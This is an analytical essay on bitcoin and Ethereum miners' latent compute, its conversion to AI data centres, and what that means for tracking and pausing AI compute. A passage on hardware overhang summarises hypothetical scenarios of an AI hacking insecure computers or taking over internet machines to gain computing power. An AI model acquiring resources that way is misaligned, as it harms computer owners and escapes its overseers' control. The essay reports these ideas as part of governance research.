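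Core Scientific, Riot, Hut 8 and TeraWulf's Anthropic project together had only about 510 MW of AI capacity running by the autumn. Allowing for other companies, cooling, and mines already cleared for building work, conversions might have displaced 1,000 MW of mining. That much power can run 35 to 57 EH/s, depending on the age of the machines, which is a fifth to a third of the 182 EH/s that the network had lost by August. The true share is probably lower, because some of the AI halls are on new sites and some of the displaced machines were put back into use elsewhere.

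Hashprice fell from about $35 in November 2025 to $29.36 a year later because bitcoin had lost about half its value since its peak. If conversions alone had removed the machines, the remaining miners would have earned more.

Because a converted mine would not have resumed mining in October, the autumn recovery suggests that many machines had only been switched off, some perhaps to avoid the summer peaks in Texas.

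The shift to AI may have reduced hashrate more by discouraging new mines than by closing existing ones. Spencer Marr, president of the mining company Sangha Renewables, says in CoinDesk's *The Subtle Way AI Data Centers Boost Bitcoin Mining Economics* that every potential mining investment now has to compete with using the same site for AI. Hashrate figures don't capture mines that were never built. A low bitcoin price also makes AI leases more attractive, so the effects of price and of the shift to AI are linked.

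### Why mining may move abroad

When American mines close, the difficulty adjustment raises the income of miners everywhere else. The closed mines' machines have no other use, so their owners will sell them cheaply to anyone with power cheap enough to run them. Jaran Mellerud, whose company sells mining hardware and hosting, predicted in late 2024 that competition from AI would push the American share of hashrate below 20% by 2030, and that Africa and Southeast Asia would gain share. Cambridge estimated that the American share was about 38% in early 2022.

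The best precedent is China's 2021 ban, which shut down around half the network. Mining difficulty still returned to its old peak after 253 days, because bitcoin was valuable and miners could move their machines to other countries. The current slump in difficulty is much shallower but had lasted 402 days by 5 December 2026, which is another reason to attribute it to the bitcoin price rather than a shortage of places to mine.

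Marr accepts that miners can move, but points out that the world has a limited amount of very cheap power. AI data centres need steady supply and good connections, so miners may increasingly be left with sites that have surplus hydropower, waste gas, or wind farms far from any large power line.

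## How much latent compute did mining hold?

By autumn 2026, four of the largest landlords among the miners had about 510 MW of AI capacity running, and probably less than a tenth of Ethereum's old mining cards had gone into commercial AI. Whether that is a lot depends on how much latent compute the miners started with.

### Latent compute and hardware overhang

People who write about the future of AI often use a similar-sounding term, hardware overhang, which has more to do with software. If researchers need decades to work out how to build a powerful AI while chips keep getting cheaper, the world will already have enough hardware to run many copies of it by the time the software works.

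In late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated how quickly an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky's essay *Hard takeoff*, written for that debate, contains one of the earliest uses of the term. He argued that computers had become extremely fast but nobody knew how to make them think, so getting AI right could cause a sudden jump.

The same essay describes a "resource bonanza", which is closer to latent compute. In its example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its next set of improvements to itself. It then gets more computing power by breaking into badly protected computers across the internet, or by finding profitable work and renting more machines. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five.

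Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk with Carl Shulman, argues that human-level AI should have more gradual effects if it comes early, before an overhang has built up, than if it comes late. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and further growth will depend on how fast hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, chips will be far better than necessary by the time someone solves the problem, and the developers can run many copies at once.

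Later definitions vary. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, combined both ideas in a passage quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). He expected the first AI to run on a computer far faster than it needed, and also to find an internet of machines to take over. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) likewise includes hardware that people could repurpose. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes algorithms more, and gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it a further 43,000 times faster. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several conflicting definitions, and recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time.

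A bitcoin mine without its ASICs is latent compute, but it adds nothing to a hardware overhang until somebody installs chips that can run AI. A data centre that its owner built for AI isn't latent compute, though any idle AI chips in it could be part of an overhang.

Better software can make old chips more useful. Stable Diffusion, an image generator small enough for many gaming cards, came out in August 2022, about three weeks before the Merge ended Ethereum mining. The next spring, hobbyists compressed the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models to about 4 GB. An 8 GB mining card could therefore do more AI work six months after the Merge than it could when it was mining ether.

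### From hashrate to H100s

There seems to be no published estimate of how much AI computing Ethereum's miners could have provided. The estimates here are rough calculations from public figures, starting with the most reliable one, memory bandwidth:

1. Just before the Merge, the network made 874 trillion guesses a second, by Kiffer and colleagues' count.
2. Each guess read 8,192 bytes from memory, so the miners' machines were reading about 7.2 exabytes (7.2 billion gigabytes) a second.
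3. An H100 can read at most 3.35 terabytes a second, so the miners had as much bandwidth as about 2.1 million H100s.

Every miner had to do these reads to solve the puzzle, so the total must be roughly right. But if ASICs supplied 40% of the hashrate, the highest share claimed, the graphics cards together had only as much bandwidth as about 1.3 million H100s.

The number of cards is less certain. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a blog post written three days after the Merge, gives roughly 20 million without explaining its source. The figure is plausible, because each of 20 million cards would have made about 44 million guesses a second, which takes 358 GB per second of bandwidth, and popular mid-range gaming cards had between about 250 and 450 GB per second. If every card had run at 250 GB per second, there would have been about 29 million of them, and at 450, about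 16 million.

Arithmetic speed is even harder to estimate because it varied so much between models. Xing lists theoretical 16-bit speeds for Nvidia's special mining cards, which range from 10 to 22 TFLOPS for the four cheaper models. At 15 TFLOPS each, 20 million cards could do 300 million TFLOPS. An H100 can do about 990, so the fleet had the arithmetic speed of about 300,000 H100s. At 10 TFLOPS per card, it would equal about 200,000 H100s, and at 22, about 440,000. Newer gaming cards with tensor cores could do more than this, and the oldest cards less.

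Matching the fleet's memory bandwidth would take seven times as many H100s as matching its arithmetic speed. This isn't surprising, because miners had chosen their cards for a puzzle that depends on memory.

### Ethereum's cards and the world's AI chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Nvidia's AI chips had a combined arithmetic speed of about 700 million TFLOPS in the third quarter of 2022. The cards used to mine Ethereum had a little over 40% as much.

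Ethereum's mining fleet had more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's AI chips. If those chips had all been A100s and V100s, they could have read about 4 exabytes a second, compared with 7.2 for the mining fleet.

AI capacity has since grown so much that the old mining fleet would add little to it. The table's 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the earlier figures come from Epoch AI's Nvidia series.

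| AI chips | Arithmetic, in H100s | Ethereum's cards as a share of this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, third quarter of 2022 | 0.7 million | 42% |
| Nvidia, last quarter of 2023 | 1.4 million | 21% |
| Nvidia, last quarter of 2024 | 3.9 million | 8% |
| All large chipmakers, end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.5% |

The first three rows overstate Ethereum's share because they leave out Google's chips and some others. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power today, by Epoch AI's count. If the same was true in 2022, the share in the first row would be about a quarter.

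These totals are also estimates, which Epoch AI pieces together from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Not all the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running, and those in use were probably equivalent to between 12 and 16 million H100s.

The stock of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025, so companies bought the equivalent of about 13 million H100s that year. About every eight days, they added as much arithmetic capacity as Ethereum's entire mining fleet had. At the growth Epoch AI expected for 2026, the total should now be between 40 and 60 million H100 equivalents.

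### How much of it could AI have used?

The 300,000 figure assumes that the cards could do AI work as well as H100s with the same total speed, which is far too generous. Four factors reduce the estimate.

One is the cards' age. Ethereum's miners used about 130 watts per card, if the blog post's figures for cards and electricity are right. An H100 draws about ten times as much, including its share of the cooling, but does 66 times as much arithmetic, so many of the older cards would have struggled to earn enough to cover their electricity costs.

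Memory was another limit. Every card still mining in 2022 had enough memory for a small compressed language model, but few had enough for the larger models that most paying customers wanted.

The cards also had many owners. Hive's 38,000 Nvidia cards were only about 0.2% of the fleet of 20 million. An AI developer that wanted a large part of the fleet would have had to deal with thousands of owners, and many of the cards were in people's homes. By contrast, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can decide what most of it does.

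Finally, the slow links between the cards rule out most training of large models.

The table applies the first three of these to the 300,000. All the fractions are guesses, and the spread between the columns shows roughly how much the results depend on them.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share new enough to be worth running | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Share of that useful despite small memory | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
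| Share of that whose owners would do AI work | 1/20 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| What is left, in H100s | About 900 | 15,000 | 75,000 |

In the middle case, Ethereum's miners could have added about 2% to Nvidia's AI capacity in 2022, all of it for small jobs. In the optimistic case, they could have added a little over 10%. In every case, they could have added close to zero capacity for training large models.

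The middle case is about 5% of the starting figure, which fits the earlier estimate that perhaps a few percent of the cards went into commercial AI. Hive's experience influenced both estimates, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### The power behind the machines

The same blog post puts Ethereum's electricity use at 23 million MWh a year, or about 2.6 gigawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Ethereum's miners were therefore using more power in 2022 than OpenAI was three years later.

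OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, Ethereum's power could have run the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s, which could do about eight times as much arithmetic as the cards that were using it. A developer would therefore have gained much more computing power by taking over the electricity and replacing the cards than by keeping them.

But most of that electricity was as hard to bring together in one place as the cards were. A home miner with six cards drew less than a kilowatt, and an AI data centre can't run on power from thousands of household sockets. Only the warehouses had useful grid connections, and there seems to be no figure for how much of the 2.6 gigawatts they used.

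Bitcoin miners had more power, and much more of it in one place:

| | Power | H100s' worth of chips it could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum mining, 2022 | 2.6 GW | 2.4 million |
| Large operating sites of mining companies, September 2025 | 6.3 GW | 5.6 million |
| Whole Bitcoin network | 16–22 GW | 14–20 million |

The middle row, which uses Morgan Stanley's count, is the best guide to latent compute because a developer could lease those sites one at a time. Those sites had enough power for more than a quarter of the computing capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses. The miners' large sites had over half as much power as those chips needed.

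Little of this power has reached AI yet. The four landlords had 510 MW running, about 8% of the 6.3 GW. Even if the whole industry had converted 1,000 MW, the share would be only 16%.

Signed contracts cover far more. Core Scientific, Riot and Hut 8 had leased out about 3,200 MW of IT capacity by the autumn. With cooling and losses, that might take 3,800 MW from the grid, about 60% of the power at the large operating sites. Some of that capacity is at new sites, though, so miners have promised AI a smaller share of their old mining power.

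### A prediction from 2018

A card that can do two jobs could in theory switch between them all the time. Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018), in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, predicted that miners would do exactly this. They worked at Algorithmia, a company that ran a marketplace for algorithms, and had designed a way to buy AI models through Ethereum:

1. A customer publishes training data and a way of scoring models, and deposits a reward.
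2. Anyone can train a model on the data and submit it.
3. The customer reveals some test data that the competitors haven't seen.
4. A program on the blockchain scores the models and pays whoever submitted the best one.

Kurtulmus and Daniel expected such contracts to create a clear market price for training on GPUs. Miners could then compare this price with what mining paid at any moment and choose the more profitable job. Data scientists would run pools of miners and share the rewards with them.

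The contracts themselves were never likely to handle serious AI work, partly for reasons given in the paper. Storing MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, on Ethereum would have cost about $302,500 at January 2018 prices. Programs on the blockchain could use only whole numbers, and limits on computation ruled out many deep neural networks.

A market price for GPU time developed through ordinary rental websites and cloud companies. Miners also switched quickly between coins. Kiffer and colleagues believe most large mining pools (groups of miners who share rewards) were already working on several coins before the Merge, partly so they could move to whichever paid best.

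There is much less evidence that owners switched back and forth between mining and AI. After the Merge, renting out a card paid so much more than mining that an owner with a customer had no reason to go back to mining. Some owners probably mined while they had no customer, but nobody seems to have counted them.

The prediction would have been more likely to hold before the Merge. Mining income per unit of computation later settled at about an eighth of its earlier level, so a Hive card that earned $100 a year from mining in late 2023 might have earned very roughly $800 a year from ether in 2022, and more in the boom of 2021. At that level of income, mining could have competed with the less profitable AI jobs. But there was little demand then for renting gaming cards for AI, and most mining rigs were unsuitable for it. Hive had to buy new servers and networking, which nobody would do just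 to switch for an hour.

Switching has since become even less likely because large GPU contracts and site leases run for years. Miners still respond to hourly prices, but only by turning off their machines when electricity is expensive.

### Did mining slow AI down or speed it up?

Mining might have delayed AI by taking chips. Ethereum miners bought at least a tenth of all GPUs during the shortage of 2020 to 2022, when buyers could often find cards only on the resale market. Some people who worry about the risks of AI have argued that mining sped AI up in the long run, because miners' money helped pay for better GPUs and more chip factories.

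The case for a delay looks weak for the largest AI developers, because they mostly used data-centre chips while miners mostly bought gaming cards. In that generation, Samsung made Nvidia's gaming chips and TSMC made its A100 data-centre chip. According to Epoch AI's figures, the combined speed of Nvidia's AI chips roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2022. This growth of about 2.5-fold a year was slightly faster than the average since 2019.

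The supply of AI chips might have grown even faster without mining, but the difference would have been limited. If mining had taken a tenth of the chips AI would otherwise have had, which is surely an overestimate, growth of 2.3-fold a year would have made up the shortfall in about a month and a half.

Students, hobbyists and university groups had better reason to complain, because they often used the same gaming cards as miners. They also benefited when mining ended, since cheap second-hand cards were available just as the first good image generators and small language models came out. A chart of eBay sales in the blog post on GPU prices shows that prices fell sharply in the year before the Merge.

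Mining revenue looks too small to have paid for AI chips. Nvidia reported $550 million in revenue from its special mining cards in its 2022 financial year, according to figures Xing collected, or about 2% of its total revenue of nearly $27 billion. Miners also bought ordinary gaming cards, but Nvidia was unclear about how many, and American regulators fined it over its disclosures for an earlier boom. If miners bought a tenth of its gaming cards by value, that would add about $1.2 billion. Mining would then have supplied less than 7% of Nvidia's revenue and, after the cost of making the cards, enough to cover perhaps a fifth of its research spending that year.

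Some of this money presumably helped. But gamers would have bought many of the same cards, though at lower prices, and Nvidia was already investing heavily in AI chips. Mining revenue also came in short bursts, which made it a poor basis for planning chips that take years to develop.

Bitmain is a more direct example because it used money from its bitcoin ASICs to design AI chips, but it has had little effect on the total supply, most of which comes from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Mining seems unlikely to have improved the software for running general calculations on GPUs, although some people have suggested it did. A mining program mainly repeats one short routine, while AI needs large libraries for multiplying tables of numbers.

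Powered sites provide a stronger argument for a speed-up because they can let a developer avoid waiting for a grid connection. People could hardly have made this argument before the first large leases in 2024.

Mining sites have added little to the world's AI capacity so far. Miners had at most about 1 gigawatt of AI capacity running in autumn 2026, when the world's AI chips needed well over 10 gigawatts. Even if the sites had raised AI capacity by a full tenth, that would equal about one month's growth in a stock of chips that triples every year. The real gain is probably smaller, because chips have also been scarce. A powered building adds nothing to the world's AI capacity if its tenant could have installed the same chips somewhere else. Similarly, other companies would probably have bought many of CoreWeave's H100s if CoreWeave hadn't.

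The effect could grow as miners finish the buildings they have leased out. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chip production keeps up that pace and grid connections don't, existing sites will matter more.

Companies have not shifted money from research to cryptocurrency on a large scale. A more speculative argument, popular when bitcoin was rising quickly, was that they might do so if a currency with a limited supply kept gaining value, and that this could slow AI. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and mining companies have moved money the other way, with Riot selling bitcoin to pay for data centres.

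Mining probably made very little difference to the largest AI developers before 2022, and it is hard to say whether it sped them up or slowed them down. Since 2024, mining sites have probably sped them up slightly, by days or weeks.

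## What does the pivot mean for tracking and limiting AI compute?

Some researchers want governments to track, and perhaps limit, the computing power that AI developers have. Cryptocurrency mines make this harder because their owners can turn them into AI data centres without asking for a new grid connection.

### Why govern AI through its chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy. Chips are physical objects, so regulators can count them and sellers can refuse to supply them. A large AI project needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders have a chance of finding it. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactured most of them, using machines that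 only the Dutch company ASML made.

The paper's suggestions included an international register of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies report very large training runs. The US government had already taken a similar step in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any very large computing cluster they acquired or possessed, including its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

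Later proposals go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which would ban training runs above a limit. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ total operations. About 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could reach the lowest limit in a month, using about 1.3 MW. Reaching the highest in a month would take about a million H100s and 1,300 MW, more than any single mine has.

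The strictest of the four is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would require monitoring even for a group of 16 H100s. That many chips use about as much power as six Antminer S21s, so electricity records would be little help in finding them. The draft also relies on sales records and inspections.

### Mines among the large power users

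A large electrical load doesn't identify an AI site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night, which its utility would certainly notice, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw that much around the clock.

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 American mines but could estimate the maximum demand of only 101. Those 101 averaged about 100 MW each and could together draw 10,275 MW, roughly as much power as all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. Anyone who treated large loads as a sign of AI would therefore have greatly overestimated AI capacity.

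A site's use can also change while its power draw stays much the same. Rockdale, Texas, has housed an aluminium smelter, then bitcoin mines, and now AMD's AI operations as well.

Utilities might learn more from when a site uses power than from how much it uses. If a Texas mine stopped switching off on hot summer afternoons, its utility would have a reason to ask what had changed. But this would be weak evidence of a switch to AI, because miners also keep running when bitcoin pays well.

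Asking the owners would be simpler, and EIA planned a mandatory monthly survey of miners from February to July 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) reports that EIA withdrew the survey on 1 March 2024, during negotiations with mining companies that followed legal action, and had not tried again by April 2026. The best official count of American mines is therefore almost three years old. EIA compiled it from trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' replies to members of Congress.

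The EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centres in March 2026 and plans a mandatory survey afterwards. If that survey leaves out mines, it could miss sites that are about to convert. The Clean Cloud Act, a bill in Congress, would collect information from mines, data centres and their electricity suppliers. But it would do so by amending the Clean Air Act, so it isn't designed to count AI chips.

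Applications for power have the same weakness. In December 2025, cryptocurrency mines accounted for about 20 of the 226 gigawatts of large connections that customers had requested in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service. A regulator who excluded those 20 gigawatts as irrelevant to AI would have to check again each time a site found a new tenant.

### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

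Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards. A developer might be able to spread one training run over many medium-sized sites, such as twenty with 5,000 H100s each, and inspectors can't count on finding every site of that size. Most data centres have nothing to do with AI, so visiting them all would waste effort and could expose unrelated government secrets. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips.

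The history of bitcoin mining supports this argument. A mine has no AI chips until a tenant or the owner installs them, so if inspectors had visited all 137 American mines in 2024, they would probably have found very few AI chips. Sales records would lead inspectors more directly to the sites receiving these chips, such as the halls in Childress for which IREN ordered GPUs from Dell.

Sales records have also produced better results so far than searches for buildings. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but have located the buildings for only 15%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the search for buildings covered only very large ones.

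The GPUs that mined Ethereum are harder to track. Miners had already bought them, mostly as ordinary gaming cards, and a register that starts at the factory can't account for cards sold before it began. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), think recalling the consumer GPUs that people already own would be impractical. Restrictions on new ones would then achieve little for the burden they impose, so Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer cards altogether. Scher and Thiergart are more worried and cite crypto mining as a precedent for pooling many people's hardware, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a large attempt.

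The evidence from the Merge so far favours an exemption, since few of the cards seem to have reached commercial AI and they were almost useless for training large models. The case would weaken if new training methods needed much less memory and communication between cards.

Mining cards also show the risk of exempting chips based on their official specifications. Hobbyists restored most of what Nvidia had disabled on the CMP 170HX. Nvidia had added those limits for commercial reasons, so limits designed for security might hold up better, but a manufacturer can't easily check whether they do. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that vendors can no longer see how a GPU is used once they have shipped it, and that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor this.

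Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and data centres. Judging by the miners' leases, watching data centres is useful because it gives earlier warning. Riot announced its Corsicana lease ten months before the first 400 MW was due, and the tenant will probably install most of its chips near the end of that period. A regulator could forecast capacity from leases and building permits, then count it as chips are delivered.

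### Would powered mines undermine a pause?

If governments agreed to stop adding AI capacity for a few years, cryptocurrency mines could weaken the agreement a lot or hardly at all, depending on what it covered.

If governments stopped only new data centres or new grid connections, they would leave a large gap, because developers could keep installing chips at mines that already had power. The miners' large operating sites alone could power about 5.6 million H100s. New York's one-year pause on permits may have a similar gap.

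If the pause covered conversions too, mines could still help AI capacity grow faster after the pause ended. Judging by Riot's and TeraWulf's projects, preparing a powered site takes six months to two years, compared with two and a half to five years for a new grid connection. A developer with a powered site might therefore restart six months to four and a half years sooner than one who needs a new connection.

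The advantage would probably be smaller in practice. Developers could apply for grid connections during the pause and have them ready when it ended, unless the agreement prevented that. If mining stayed as unprofitable as it was in early December 2026, some miners might also sell their sites or give up their connections before the pause ended.

If the pause also stopped chip production, the mines would have to wait for factories to restart. Making enough chips to fill the miners' large sites would then take the world's entire output for about five months at the 2025 rate of sales. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production if necessary, because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, only three companies make their high-speed memory, and ASML is still the only supplier of the key machines.

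The worst sudden jump in AI compute would follow a pause in which factories kept making chips and owners stored them. Powered sites would then matter a great deal, because developers could fill them with the stored chips as fast as electricians could prepare the halls. But the stockpile would be the bigger problem, and a limit on chip production would prevent it.

### Who would report to the regulator?

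A rule that requires companies to report their AI computing power has to name the company responsible, which is difficult when several firms share a site. At River Bend, Hut 8 is the landlord, Fluidstack is the tenant, and Anthropic is due to use the computers. In an arrangement like this, each firm would normally know different things:

| Firm | What it knows | What it may not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
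| Landlord | Location, power use, cooling, opening dates | How many chips there are and what they do |
| GPU cloud | Number and type of chips, who rents them and for how long | What its customers are training |
| AI developer | What it trains and how much computing that takes | Who else uses the site |

Executive Order 14110 applied to companies that acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster. That wording fits the chips' owner, but a landlord could argue that it possessed only the building. Scher and Thiergart propose that large compute providers report the locations of their AI data centres, with a lower size threshold than the order seemed to set and inspections to verify the reports.

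The owner of the chips is probably the best firm to put in charge of reporting, because it has to know how many it bought and where they are. The landlord's electricity figures would be a useful check on those reports. A tenant that reported 20,000 H100s at a site drawing 200 MW would have to explain the difference, since that many chips need only about 26 MW. Developers would still have to report their own training runs.

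Regulators would also need to match reports that cover the same site. If all three firms at River Bend reported its 245 MW, adding up the reports without matching them would count that capacity three times. IREN's arrangement with Microsoft is simpler because IREN owns both the data halls and the chips.

Public announcements can't replace such reports. Listed miners tell investors how many megawatts they have leased to a tenant and for how much, but seldom how many chips the tenant will install. Riot and Hut 8 have not even named some of their largest tenants.

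### The American rule on remote access

Export controls are the main way governments already restrict AI computing power. The US has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for years it did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls, concluded that its rules didn't cover computing power supplied through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

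BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the exporter knows will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Social media companies and online shops can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

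Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which need roughly 1 MW. Operators can't stay below it by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the rule counts their combined performance.

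The rule also applies if a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. Its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

Most of the large leases miners have signed are for American sites with American tenants, so the rule should have little direct effect on them. It matters more for miners abroad, particularly if mining shifts towards Southeast Asia, as some in the industry expect. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless the company receiving them has American headquarters or an American parent. The owner of a bitcoin mine in Malaysia can keep mining as before, but would have to consider these rules before importing AI chips.

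Data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers. This could be awkward for a former miner that leases a building to a GPU cloud, because the chips' end users are its tenant's customers, not its own. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Old mining cards where new chips are scarce

Export controls have also made discarded mining cards more interesting in China. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it could no longer sell A100s and H100s there. In October 2023 the US extended the ban to the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090 gaming card. It restricted the H20 in April 2025. The resulting shortage was one reason Xing tested the CMP 170HX.

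Nvidia's mining cards are too few to make much difference. Xing estimates from one year's revenue that Nvidia sold between about 460,000 and 640,000 of them, and believes the true number is higher. The estimated cards have about the same theoretical arithmetic capacity as 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.12 million AI chips to China, so even if all those cards had ended up there, they would have added only about 1%.

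Gaming cards from former mining rigs are far more numerous and could help Chinese students and small companies run modest models. But a leading Chinese developer that lost access to rented Nvidia chips abroad would need much better chips than these.
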